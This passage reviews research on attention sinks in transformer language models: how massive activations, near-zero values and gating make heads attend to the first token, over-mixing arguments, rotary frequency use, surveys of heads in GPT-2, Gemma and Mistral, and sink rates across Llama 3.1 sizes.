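Sun and colleagues tested whether the model needs these numbers by overwriting them at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero cut Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on five question sets from 69 to 37 percent, with accuracy close to guessing on several of the sets. Setting them to their average values did not change accuracy. The model therefore depends on these numbers, but uses them as constants.

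### Why the first token gets it

Because the first token can attend only to itself, each head's output for it is a single value vector. Every later token gets an average of several value vectors, which is usually shorter. Peng and colleagues estimate the difference with a simplified model, in which every value vector has length one and the same cosine $\alpha$ with a common direction. The expected squared length of the output at position $i$ is then

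$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^2$$

For the first token, the sum and the length are both one. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over 64 tokens, with $\alpha = 0.5$, the length is 0.51. The effect in real models is smaller but in the same direction. In Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, the average length of the first layer's attention output falls from 0.87 at position 0 to 0.59 at position 64.

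Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, traced how Llama-2-7B turns this modest difference into a massive activation. A few hidden units in the second layer's feed-forward network have unusually large weights. One of them, unit 7890, responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to the others. Its output weights are close to zero except in a few coordinates, including coordinate 2533, one of the two where Sun and colleagues found massive activations.

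Two interventions support this account. When Li and colleagues blocked the token at position 10 from attending to anything before it, that token also became a sink. The same happened when they multiplied the deviation of the token's attention output from the average value vector by a factor. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not produce a sink, so a longer vector is not enough. The output has to differ from the average as an unmixed value vector does.

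The layer where this happens varies between models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) locates it at layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. In that layer, the normalisation step before the feed-forward network amplifies the first token more than the others, and the feed-forward network then produces most of the amplification. First-token attention begins in the next layer. Qwen3-4B has no BOS token, so its massive activation cannot simply reflect a fixed marker at the start of every text.

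Removing the BOS token from models that normally have one affects some much more than others. Peng and colleagues found that the sink rate of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 93.7 to 89.4 percent, with almost all of the drop in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the rate was 95.4 percent with or without BOS. In Mistral-7B, the sink rate fell from 87.5 to 1.9 percent. Peng and colleagues suggest that Mistral's sliding attention window, which hides the first token from later ones, kept the model from learning a sink based on position. Some of Mistral's sinks may also have moved to other tokens. When Sun and colleagues ran an earlier version of Mistral-7B without a BOS token, they found massive activations on delimiters as well as on the first token. A sink rate for position 0 would not count sinks on those delimiters.

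### From a large vector to a constant key

Before each attention layer, the model normalises every token's vector. Llama and many other models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $g$:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_c = \frac{x_c}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{m} x_m^2}}\; g_c$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the token's vector. Suppose two of the first token's 4,096 entries are 2,557 and −1,507, the average values that Sun and colleagues report for Llama-2-7B, and the rest have a magnitude of 0.2. The divisor is then about 46. Before the gains are applied, the two large entries become 55 and −32, and the others shrink to a magnitude of 0.004. In an ordinary token whose entries all have a magnitude of 0.2, the divisor is 0.2 and every entry becomes 1 or −1. Normalisation thus almost erases any information about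 the first token's identity in its small entries.

The gains change the numbers but not the outcome. In the normalised vector that enters the third layer of Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues found that the largest entry was still 263 times the average. If a single coordinate $c$ dominates completely, the first token's key depends on only one row of the head's key matrix $W_K$:

$$k_0 \approx \pm\sqrt{d}\; g_c\, (W_K)_{c,:}$$

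This key is the same for every text, and so is the value vector, which likewise reduces to row $c$ of the value matrix. Training can therefore adjust the first token's key and value separately by changing one row in each matrix.

A large vector also has a more stable direction during training. Peng and colleagues show that a small change to a vector alters its normalised direction by an amount inversely proportional to the vector's root mean square. In the example above, the same change would turn the first token's vector only about 1/230 as much as it would turn an ordinary token's vector.

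### Aligned queries and small values

The first token's score depends on the lengths of the query and the key and on the angle between them:

$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_0}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{\lVert q_i \rVert\,\lVert k_0 \rVert \cos(q_i, k_0)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Here $d_h$ is the width of the head. In Llama-3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is shorter than the others, which by itself would lower its score. The score is high because the queries of later tokens point in nearly the same direction as this key. For example, suppose the product of the query and key lengths, divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$, is 12 for the first token and 20 for the rest. With cosines of 0.7 and −0.1, the scores are 8.4 and −2, which differ by 10.4, as in the earlier example with 2,000 tokens.

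Measured attention scores have a similar pattern. Sun and colleagues found that once massive activations appear, scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative, while scores for the tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. Heads also differ in how strongly they favour the sink. In the third layer of Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues found that nearly every query gives the sink a positive score in heads where the sink's key aligns closely with the main direction of the query matrix.

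Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector in Llama-3-8B is also much shorter than average, so the sink contributes only a little to the attention output. Sun and colleagues split the attention output of Llama-2-7B into the part from tokens with massive activations and the part from all other tokens. The first part was nearly identical for every query token and very similar across texts. The sink thus adds a roughly constant vector to the residual stream.

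In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use this vector by setting the first token's value to zero in two Qwen3 models. The table gives scores on MMLU and averages over nine benchmarks.

| | Qwen3-8B, MMLU | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-14B, MMLU | Qwen3-14B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 75.4 | 70.4 | 79.1 | 66.9 |
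| Zeroed in heads with average sink weight above 0.75 | 75.5 | 70.4 | 79.1 | 67.1 |
| Zeroed in every head | 50.3 | 64.1 | 74.7 | 65.9 |

Zeroing the first token's value in every head lowers the smaller model's MMLU score by 25 points, which is not a negligible loss, although Fu and colleagues describe it as one. Their results support the narrower conclusion that the first token's value has no measurable use in heads with a strong sink, but that the model relies on it in at least some of the other heads.

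### The sink as a gate

If the sink's value is close to zero, its attention weight controls how much the head contributes. To see this, separate the first token from the rest of the sum:

$$o_i = A_{i0}\,v_0 + (1 - A_{i0})\sum_{j=1}^{i} \tilde{A}_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad \tilde{A}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{i0}}$$

The weights $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ sum to one, so the sum on the right is the output that the head would produce if the first token did not exist. With $v_0 \approx 0$, this becomes

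$$o_i \approx (1 - A_{i0})\sum_{j=1}^{i} \tilde{A}_{ij}\,v_j$$

The factor $1 - A_{i0}$ is the implicit gate. The following table compares two sink weights for a head that splits its remaining attention 70, 20 and 10 percent among three tokens, assuming the renormalised sum has length 1.

| Sink weight | Implicit gate | Weights on the three tokens | Length of their contribution | Sink's contribution if its value has length 0.1 |
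|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.035, 0.010, 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.56, 0.16, 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

The head favours the same tokens in both cases, but its output from them is sixteen times larger in the second. The last column shows where the approximation fails. When the gate is almost closed, even a sink value one tenth as long as the renormalised sum contributes more than all the other tokens combined. A nearly closed head therefore adds a small, nearly constant vector, as Sun and colleagues observed. The gate describes only the part of the output that depends on the text.

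The gate can also be written with the sigmoid function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score that token $i$ gives token $j$, and let $S_i$ be the sum of the exponentials for every token except the first:

$$1 - A_{i0} = \frac{S_i}{S_i + e^{s_{i0}}} = \sigma\left(\ln S_i - s_{i0}\right), \qquad S_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} e^{s_{ij}}$$

The gate opens when the combined score of the other tokens exceeds the sink's score, so a single strong match between query and key can both select a token and open the gate. If 100 other tokens each score 0 and the sink scores 7.55, the gate is 0.05. If the score of one of those tokens rises to 8.92, the gate opens to 0.80, and that token receives 79 percent of the total weight.

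The sink's score needs a larger lead over the other scores in longer texts, because $S_i$ grows with the number of tokens. With the same scores but 2,000 irrelevant tokens instead of 100, the gate would be half open, at 0.51, even though there was no relevant token to attend to.

Some newer models have an explicit gate. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next calculates one for each head from the token's vector, without using the attention scores. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models add a learned term to the softmax denominator, which replaces $s_{i0}$ with a constant for each head. In ordinary attention, $s_{i0}$ varies with the query, so a query that points more directly at the sink can also close the gate. Fu and colleagues compare all three designs to a mixture of experts, a network that activates only some of its parts for each token.

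The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is an example of this gate. Barbero and colleagues measured the head's value vectors on a short sentence and found that the BOS token had the shortest vector and the apostrophe had the longest. The head is in the model's first layer, so no earlier layer could have created a massive activation, and the sink must rely on the BOS token's own embedding. This would explain why removing the BOS token from Llama models weakens sinks mainly in the first two layers.

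### Why repeated averaging can erase differences

The over-mixing argument starts from the fact that averaging makes values more alike. For example, suppose a network consists only of attention, leaves value vectors unchanged, and reads two tokens with the values 0 and 1. The first token attends only to itself and stays at 0. The second divides its attention evenly between the two, so its value falls to 0.5 after one layer, 0.25 after two and about 0.001 after ten, when the tokens are almost impossible to tell apart.

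In 2021 Dong and colleagues proved that token representations converge exponentially with depth in pure attention networks where every token can attend to every other. This is known as rank collapse, because the matrix of token vectors approaches rank one. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, extended the result to causal masks and many others. Let $\mu$ be the distance between the token vectors and their mean. After $t$ layers,

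$$\mu \le C\,(1 - \epsilon^r)^{t/r}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $\epsilon$ is a lower bound on the attention weight from any token to a token it can attend to. The number of layers needed for information to travel from the first token to the most distant one is $r$, which is 1 under an ordinary causal mask. A sliding window slows the collapse by increasing $r$, because information has to pass through intermediate tokens. More sharply focused attention also slows the collapse, by lowering $\epsilon$.

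Dong and colleagues conjectured that normalisation does not stop tokens from converging. Wu and colleagues showed that this is true for some value matrices but not all. If the value matrices only rotate or reflect vectors, the tokens still converge under broad conditions. With other value matrices and normalisation, the tokens can settle into stable arrangements of any rank from one to full.

These results concern networks without residual connections or feed-forward layers. Real transformers have both, and Barbero and colleagues point out that strict rank collapse occurs only in linear systems. They also consider a weaker condition, representational collapse. When a text ends with the same token twice, the vectors of those two tokens can become too similar to distinguish as the text before them grows longer. Rank collapse implies representational collapse, which can also occur without it.

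Sinks can prevent mixing only if each token keeps its own vector in the residual stream and the head adds almost nothing to it. In a pure attention network, which has no residual stream, a perfect sink would make every token attend only to the first, so all tokens would have the same vector after one layer.

### Bounding how far a change spreads

To include the residual stream, Barbero and colleagues ask how much a small change to one token can affect another after $L$ layers. Let $x_s^{(0)}$ be the initial vector of token $s$ and $x_t^{(L)}$ the final vector of token $t$. They prove that

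$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_t^{(L)}}{\partial x_s^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } s \to t} w^{(1)} w^{(2)} \cdots w^{(L)}$$

The constant $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. A path is one way for information to get from $s$ to $t$. At each layer, the information either stays at its current token or moves to a later token that attends to the current one. The weight $w$ of a step from token $a$ to token $b$ is the attention that $b$ gives to $a$, summed over all heads. If $a$ and $b$ are the same token, the residual stream adds one to the weight.

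Suppose a network with two layers and one head per layer processes three tokens, at positions 0, 1 and 2. If the token at position 1 changes, the change can reach position 2 by two paths. It can stay at position 1 in the first layer and move to position 2 in the second, or move to position 2 in the first layer and stay there in the second.

With even attention, token 1 gives itself a weight of 1/2, and token 2 gives 1/3 to each token. The sum over both paths is

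$$\left(1+\tfrac12\right)\cdot\tfrac13 + \tfrac13\cdot\left(1+\tfrac13\right) = 0.94$$

Now let both tokens put 0.9 of their attention on the first. Token 1 keeps 0.1 for itself, and token 2 gives 0.05 to token 1 and 0.05 to itself. The sum becomes

$$(1+0.1)\cdot 0.05 + 0.05\cdot(1+0.05) = 0.11$$

With ten layers instead of two, the sums are 80 and 0.96. The sink reduces the bound by a factor of 9 in the two-layer network and 83 in the ten-layer network.

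But the sink raises the bound for a change in the first token itself, from 1.28 to 2.79 in the two-layer example. This does no harm if the first token's vector is the same for every text, as a fixed BOS token or a massive activation ensures. The sink makes the model less sensitive to changes in ordinary tokens by making it depend more on a token that hardly ever changes.

### The Gemma 7B test

Barbero and colleagues tested the idea by replacing "greatest" with "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare. The number of tokens stayed the same, so they could compare every token's vector at every layer before and after the change. The difference stayed fairly contained with the BOS token in place, but was much larger and spread to many more tokens without it.

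They also asked Gemma 7B to add up longer and longer lists of numbers, and measured how far the final token vectors lay from their mean. The vectors were more spread out with the BOS token than without it, and the gap widened as the lists grew. They then plotted the attention patterns of four heads on another sentence. Removing BOS made these patterns smoother, as the over-mixing argument predicts.

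All of this fits the argument, but the evidence for how changes spread is a heat map for one changed word in one paragraph. Removing the BOS token may also impair a model that always saw it at the start of its training texts, and an impaired model could be more sensitive to changes for many reasons besides the missing sink. A cleaner test would weaken the sink without changing the input or the model's accuracy.

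### The prediction about size, and its weakness

The path sum grows with the number of layers, because each layer multiplies the number of routes a change can take. More heads increase the weight of each step, and longer texts add intermediate tokens. Barbero and colleagues therefore predict stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Their measurements of Llama 3.1 and small models trained with different context lengths agree with this prediction.

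However, the theorem does not show that training needs sinks, because it gives only an upper limit on the effect of a change, and the actual effect can be small even when the limit is high. The factor $C^L$ makes the limit especially loose for deep models. A model could also reduce its sensitivity by using smaller output matrices, which would lower $C$, or by attending mainly to nearby tokens, and the proof gives no reason to expect a sink instead.

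The proof also assumes that attention weights stay fixed when a token changes. In a real model, replacing a token alters queries and keys, so it can redirect attention. Gu and colleagues found sinks even in Pythia-14M, which has only 14 million parameters. If sinks existed only to protect deep networks from over-mixing, they should be weakest in models like this.

### Early tokens gain influence with depth

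The same group that studied masks and normalisation offers another argument that depth favours the first token. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, multiply the attention matrices of successive layers. Entry $(i,j)$ of the product $A^{(t)} \cdots A^{(0)}$ is the share of token $i$'s final vector that comes from token $j$, directly or through other tokens. They prove that under a causal mask,

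$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left(A^{(t)} \cdots A^{(0)}\right)_{i0} = 1$$

As layers are added, every token except the first contributes exponentially less to the last token's vector, approaching zero. In a three-token network with even attention, the first token supplies 33 percent of that vector after one layer, 61 percent after two and 99.8 percent after ten. Its share grows because the last token also attends to intermediate tokens, which already contain part of the first.

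The theorem assumes one head per layer and omits residual connections and feed-forward layers. Residual connections slow the effect. If each layer in the example adds its output to the token's existing vector, the first token's share is 90 percent after ten layers.

This result concerns accumulated influence, not the attention pattern of any one head. In the example, the first token comes to dominate even though every layer spreads its attention evenly. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why heads in deep layers put most of their weight on position 0. It does help explain why the weight would go to that position rather than another, since every other token depends on the first, directly or indirectly.

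Evidence from other masks fits this explanation. Wu and colleagues prove that with a sliding window, influence still converges on the first token of the whole text, but more slowly. If the first several tokens can all attend to one another, influence converges on that group. Gu and colleagues had found sinks in the same places in small trained models. With a sliding window, the sink appeared at the start of the text rather than of each window, and when the first several tokens could all attend to one another, it appeared among them. Position encodings that favour nearby tokens work against the bias but do not always cancel it.

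### Where the explanations differ

Gu and colleagues emphasise that the softmax forces a head to put its spare attention somewhere, Fu and colleagues emphasise gating, and Barbero and colleagues emphasise protection against over-mixing. All three explanations rely on the same mechanism, a high score combined with a small value. They are compatible, because a closed gate both disposes of spare attention and limits mixing, but they differ on what should make sinks stronger or weaker.

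| Change | Spare attention | Gating | Over-mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights no longer have to sum to one | sink disappears | sink disappears | sink disappears |
| Training texts become longer | stronger sink | stronger sink | stronger sink |
| Model becomes deeper, with the same texts | no clear prediction | no clear prediction | stronger sink |
| Text contains what the head responds to | weaker sink | weaker sink | no clear prediction |

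Gu and colleagues made the first of these changes, replacing the softmax with a sigmoid that scores each token independently. The sink rate in small models fell from 18 percent to under 1 percent, but rose to 30 percent when they forced the sigmoid weights to sum to one. This is strong evidence that the sum-to-one constraint plays a part. It doesn't rule out the other explanations, because with independent weights a head can switch off or limit mixing without a sink, by giving every token a low weight.

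The effect of longer training texts doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, because a gate also needs a stronger sink to stay closed when there are more irrelevant tokens, as the calculation with 2,000 tokens showed. Comparing models of different depths is more informative, since only the over-mixing argument clearly predicts that deeper models need stronger sinks on the same texts. The apostrophe head is evidence for gating, because its sink weight depends on whether an apostrophe is present, but it is only one head.

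An experiment by Li and colleagues raises doubts about whether models need the gate. They trained models with 152 million parameters in which each head's output is normalised before it reaches the output matrix. If the sink's value is zero, this step cancels the factor $1 - A_{i0}$ by rescaling small and large outputs to the same size, so attending to the sink no longer shrinks the head's output. First-token attention largely disappeared, and the validation loss, a measure of prediction error, improved from 2.78 to 2.74.

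Li and colleagues attribute the weaker sinks to a smaller difference between the first token's attention output and that of other tokens. The sinks could equally have weakened because they have no use if they cannot suppress a head's output. These small models predicted text slightly better without strong sinks.

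## Surveys of every head in a single model

In GPT-2 small, the heads whose attention depends only on position are mostly in the early layers. Vig and Belinkov measured how much each head's pattern varied between Wikipedia sentences. Many heads in the first layers varied little, including the current-token head and the even-spread head in layer 0, but the previous-token head, in layer 4, varied least.

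In higher layers, more heads respond to particular kinds of words. The five heads that attended most to determiners such as "the" were all in the first four layers, while the five that attended most to proper nouns were all in the last three. In the final layer, one head attends from a comma to the place name before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia". Another attends from the end of a noun phrase to its main noun, which helps predict the verb.

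Attention also reached furthest back in the deepest layers, but layers 0 and 1 had longer average distances than layers 2 to 4, probably because many of their heads spread their weight widely. A very precise head can also have a long average distance. The highest average, 14.2 tokens in sentences of about 28, belonged to a head in layer 5 that links words in repeated phrases.

For these findings, Vig and Belinkov filtered out attention to the first token, which receives most of the attention in the deeper layers. A deep head can therefore count as content-dependent even if its full attention pattern hardly changes from one input to another.

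### A census of Mistral-7B

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* surveyed all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 windows of 2,048 tokens from four novels. It recorded where each head's attention weight went for 102,400 query tokens.

About 60 percent of all attention went to sinks. The share was 84 percent in layer 2 but 35 to 39 percent in layers 0 and 13. First-token attention in this model therefore rises sharply in the early layers but does not keep rising with depth.

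The 60 percent figure reflects the census's broad definition of sinks, which includes the first 64 positions and every newline. Some of these may not be real sinks. In layer 2, the residual vectors of the BOS token and the first newline were 614 and 712 times as long as the median token's, but those of later newlines were of ordinary length. A word that many heads attend to because of its meaning could also count as a sink if it takes over 5 percent of a window's attention.

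The rest of the attention divides as follows.

| Where the attention lands | Share of non-sink attention (%) |
|---|---|
| Current token | 7.2 |
| Previous token | 8.1 |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1 |
| 9 to 16 tokens back | 6.4 |
| 17 to 64 tokens back | 12.7 |
| Content words at least 65 tokens back | 18.4 |
| Function words and punctuation at least 65 tokens back | 17.3 |
| Token after an earlier match for the current one (induction) | 3.4 |
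| Earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5 |
| Numbers and formatting | 3.2 |
| Start of a sentence or paragraph | 2.5 |
| Matching quotation mark or bracket | 0.1 |

Only the first two rows specify an exact offset. Together they account for 15.3 percent of the non-sink attention, or about 6 percent of all attention.

Nearby tokens still get far more than an even share. For a query in the middle of a window, attention spread evenly over the non-sink tokens would put about 93 percent at least 65 tokens back, but the two rows for distant words hold 36 percent. Nearly half of that goes to commas, articles and other function words, mostly from heads in layer 0. The census counts this attention as idle too, because it barely helped predict the next token when tested.

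The mix of non-sink attention hardly changes with depth. The current token and the 64 before it receive 48 to 57 percent in every group of layers, distant content words 18 or 19 percent, and distant function words 13 to 22 percent. The apparent conflict with the GPT-2 survey, in which position mattered most in the lowest layers, may arise because the census records where attention goes, while Vig and Belinkov measured whether it changes with the text. A head that always attends three tokens back and a head that does so only when that token is an adjective would both add to the same row of the census. The GPT-2 sentences were also too short to include most of the distances in the census.

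Almost every head divides its attention among several categories. The median head gives only 23 percent of its non-sink attention to its largest category. The largest category is the previous token for 214 heads, the current token for 69, the band from 17 to 64 tokens back for 208, and distant content words for 490. A category that covers hundreds of tokens is more likely to rank first than a single offset is, so not all of the 490 heads specialize in retrieval. These heads occur in every layer and make up 57 percent of the heads in layers 15 to 22 and 45 percent elsewhere.

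The layers differ more clearly in how well their attention predicts the next token. The census turned the attention of selected heads into simple copying rules, added each rule to a forecaster based on word counts, and measured how often the forecaster then matched Mistral's top prediction. Rules from the heads that attend most to the current token, the previous token or the band from 9 to 16 tokens back raised the match rate by at most 0.08 percentage points. A rule from 16 heads that attend to distant earlier occurrences of the current token raised it by about 1.6 points. The best rule that picked an earlier occurrence without using attention raised it by 0.96 points.

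When the census repeated the selection on the other half of the novels, it selected 13 of the 16 heads again, all in layers 15 to 22. One of them, in layer 18, gives about half of its non-sink attention to tokens that follow an earlier match. Such a token gets 21 times the head's average weight for that distance after a one-token match, and 176 times after a two-token match. Previous-token heads could not score well on this test even if the model relied on them, because later heads use their output and the copying rules do not cover that route.

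A head's average sink weight also doesn't show how that weight varies from token to token. A head with an average of 0.6 could give the sink 60 percent of its weight on every token, or all of its weight on six tokens out of ten and none on the other four. The census reports the share of queries on which a head puts at least 90 percent of its weight on sinks, which helps separate these cases. This share is 3.8 percent for the median head and above 22.6 percent for a quarter of heads. Many heads in Mistral-7B therefore seem to put part of their weight on sinks most of the time and nearly all of it there only rarely.

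By contrast, Gu and colleagues counted 97.5 percent of Mistral-7B's heads as sink heads, using a sink-rate threshold of 0.3 on 64-token texts. The texts and definitions differ, but both results can be true. A head that puts 40 percent of its weight on the sink at every token counts as a sink head even though it never shuts off.

### Fast rotations and fixed offsets

In models with rotary encoding, a head that attends sharply to a fixed offset depends on the coordinate pairs that rotate fast, because only those pairs can distinguish a token from its neighbour by position alone. If a query and a key point the same way in the fastest pair, moving the key one token away reduces that pair's contribution to the score to cos(1), or 54 percent of its maximum. The same move leaves the slowest pair's contribution practically unchanged.

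To find where Gemma 7B builds positional patterns, Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of the queries and keys in each of the 128 rotary pairs, using ten quotations from Shakespeare. The product of the two lengths limits how much a pair can add to the attention score. Slowly rotating pairs had the longest vectors in every layer, and fast pairs were noticeable mainly in the first and last layers. Two of the 16 heads in the first layer stood out for their use of fast pairs. One attends to the current token and the other to the previous token.

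The scores show how closely these heads follow the ideal construction, in which the rotated query and key line up exactly at the target. On sample tokens, current-token heads in the first and last layers reached roughly 70 to 90 percent of the highest score that their vector lengths allow. The previous-token head reached only 18 to 45 percent, because its queries have to undo a different rotation in each pair. This was still enough to favor the previous token, which scored between 14 and 35, compared with −1 to 5 for the current one.

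Llama 3.1 8B, like Gemma, has a current-token head in its last layer, so attention at fixed offsets is not confined to the early layers. Barbero and colleagues could not say what such a head is for, because attending only to the current token resembles what the residual stream already does. They suggest it may be an accident of training.

Previous-token heads seem to cluster in the lower layers. *Through the Bottleneck* classified all 192 heads of a small model on 50 children's stories and found previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5, while all five induction heads were in layer 12. The study suggests that the induction heads share a layer because this model compresses keys and values into one small vector, but did not test this.

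*Retrofitting Unbounded Context* found a similar pattern in the weights of Mistral-7B. It traced 248 heads that match distant tokens through information carried in their keys. For 167 of them, the earlier head that contributed most was in layer 0 or 1, and these earlier heads put 49 percent of their attention on the previous token. A separate test shifted distant tokens by up to 64 positions. The heads whose scores changed were concentrated in layer 1, and more than a third of all heads showed no sensitivity to the shift.

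Sinks instead rely on the slow rotary pairs, because every later token must give the sink a high score at any distance. When the same study kept only the 15 slowest of Mistral's 64 pairs in keys more than 1,024 tokens old, the prediction loss rose by 0.03 nats. Keeping only the 15 fastest raised it by 6.85 nats and cut the sink's share of attention from 46 percent to 0.05 percent. In Gemma's apostrophe head, a band of slow pairs also produces the attention to BOS, while the fast pairs detect an apostrophe one token back.

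It is less certain that models need the very fastest pairs. Barbero and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters from scratch and left the fastest quarter of the pairs unrotated in one. That model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was slightly lower than the standard version's on Wikipedia (4.459 versus 4.463) and slightly higher on a set of instructions (6.468 versus 6.443). Its fastest remaining pair still turned a tenth of a radian per token, which may be enough for a less precise positional head. *Probing Rotary Position Embeddings through Frequency Entropy* notes that studies conflict on what the fast and slow pairs do.

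### Position in shallow layers, content in deep ones

Urrutia and colleagues scored every head of a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters by swapping blocks of text. Their prompts listed 256 people and the colour each one likes, then asked about one of them. Heads in early layers mostly kept their attention at the same positions after a swap, while attention in late layers tended to follow the moved text.

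These scores describe only the attention from the last token of one kind of prompt. They also changed with the location of the answer, which a single label for each head would hide. Behaviour was mostly symbolic when the question was about the start of the list, and shifted to positional as the answer moved towards the end.

A formal version of the same idea comes from Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Basin*. They write the expected attention to position $p$ in layer $l$ as the sum of a positional part and a content part, and compare how much the two vary:

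$$\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha_p^{(l)}\big] = f(p) + \epsilon_p^{(l)}, \qquad \rho(l) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[\epsilon_p^{(l)}\big]}{\mathrm{Var}\big[f(p)\big]}$$

Yi and colleagues derive a threshold layer that separates layers where position dominates ($\rho(l) < 1$) from layers where content dominates ($\rho(l) > 1$). But the threshold follows almost directly from their assumptions that the positional part is the same in every layer and that the variance of the content part grows with depth.

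Their experiment tests the idea indirectly, without measuring $\rho(l)$ in any layer. For each question, they retrieved five documents and used the attention in one layer to decide where in the list to put the most relevant one. Accuracy was highest when they used the shallowest layers. With this method, ten models averaged 44.7 percent accuracy on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, compared with 42.6 percent when the order was random. Shallow attention is evidently a useful guide to which list positions a model favours.

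"Position" can also refer more loosely to a document's place in a list. The models attended most to the first and last documents, but this preference vanished when Yi and colleagues removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]". The preference therefore depends on how the text marks its parts, not on token positions alone.

### Random and repeated tokens

Gu and colleagues tested whether heads attend to the first token because of what the text means. If meaning causes this sink, nonsense should weaken it, so they used tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and a single random token repeated throughout. The table gives the sink rates in percent, at a threshold of 0.3 on 64 tokens.

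| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0.0 |

The sink largely persists with random tokens, although its rate falls by 22 points in Mistral-7B. The kind of natural text matters even less, since the rates were similar across 17 sources, from court opinions to chat logs. The average attention weight on the first token could still have fallen without crossing the threshold.

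The rate falls on random tokens in all four models, which fits poorly with the idea that heads attend to the first token whenever nothing else is relevant. Random tokens should contain less that is relevant, so more heads should attend to the first token. In three of the models the rate had little room to rise, and some of the attention may have moved to other sinks. GPT2-XL's rate had room to rise but fell by 7 points.

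Repetition removes the sink in the three rotary models because identical tokens remain identical in every layer. Gu and colleagues point out that every token then has the massive activation that normally sets the first one apart, and the heads spread their attention over all of them. They also prove that the weight on any one of $t$ repeated tokens is at most

$$\frac{e^{2\xi}}{e^{2\xi} + t - 1}$$

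where $\xi$ is the product of the query and key lengths. This limit means little for short texts. With $\xi = 5$ and 64 tokens it is 0.997, so the zeros in the table are an empirical finding that the bound alone would not guarantee.

GPT2-XL keeps most of its sink in a repeated text because it adds a different learned vector at each position, which distinguishes even identical tokens. The sink follows the vector for the first position, whichever token that vector is added to. When Gu and colleagues swapped the vectors for the first and fifth positions, the sink rate fell from 62.3 to 1.4 percent at the first token and reached 57.6 percent at the fifth.

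In models trained with a BOS token, the sink can also move with that token. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* moved BOS to position 8 and found heads that gave it average weights of up to 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.94 in Mistral-7B. Position 0 still received up to 0.59 in the Llama model.

The study also concludes that replacing BOS with a random token suppresses the sink, but the evidence is weak. With the random token, the highest weight on position 0 in Llama was below 0.05, but there is no figure for ordinary text to compare it with. In Mistral it was below 0.40, and the figure for ordinary text was only 0.27. Peng and colleagues found that a larger Llama model kept nearly all of its sink heads without BOS.

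A further test measured how accurately a passage's topic could be predicted from the residual stream at each position. At the strongest sinks, which were in a Qwen model, accuracy was 22 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing. This is unsurprising, because the causal mask prevents the first token's vector from containing any information about the text that follows.

### How trivial patterns change with depth

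Fixed-offset heads appear mainly in the first layers of GPT-2 small, Gemma 7B and Mistral-7B, with a few exceptions in the middle and at the very top, so the evidence does not support the claim that trivial patterns in general become more common with depth. Deep layers look trivial because of first-token attention. In Mistral-7B, sinks take about ten times as much attention as the current and previous tokens combined.

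As depth increases, the attention sink shows something closer to a sudden increase than a gradual one. Gu and colleagues mapped first-token attention in the GPT-2, Pythia, OPT, Mistral and LLaMA families and found that it tended to be weaker in the earlier layers, but its distribution across later layers varied by model. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* reports that strong BOS heads are concentrated in the deeper layers, and suggests that the representations have settled by then, so more heads have nothing to add. That explanation would predict a gradual rise, but Mistral-7B's sink share peaks in layer 2.

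A model with few attention layers can also have a strong sink. Jamba is a hybrid model in which only 4 of 32 layers use attention, and the rest use Mamba, a different method of passing information between tokens. Gu and colleagues measured a sink rate of 88 percent in two versions of Jamba, with most of the exceptions in the third attention layer.

With a step like this, the apparent trend depends on which layers a study compares. In Mistral-7B, the share of attention on sinks more than doubles from layer 0 to layer 2, then falls by more than half by layer 13.

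## First-token attention in models of different sizes

The main evidence that first-token attention grows with model size comes from Meta's Llama 3.1 family. Barbero and colleagues ran 170 prompts through the family's three models and measured how many heads gave the BOS token an average weight above 0.8. The sink rates in the table are theirs, and the rows below them are calculated from those rates.

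| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in total | 1,024 | 5,120 | 16,128 |
| Sink rate at threshold 0.8 (%) | 45.97 | 73.49 | 78.29 |
| Heads above the threshold | 471 | 3,763 | 12,627 |
| Heads below the threshold | 553 | 1,357 | 3,501 |
| Heads below the threshold, per layer | 17 | 17 | 28 |

The share of heads below the threshold falls from 54 to 22 percent, but their number grows more than sixfold. The 70B model has twice as many heads per layer as the 8B model but about the same number below the threshold, so the 32 additional heads in each layer are, in effect, all sink heads.

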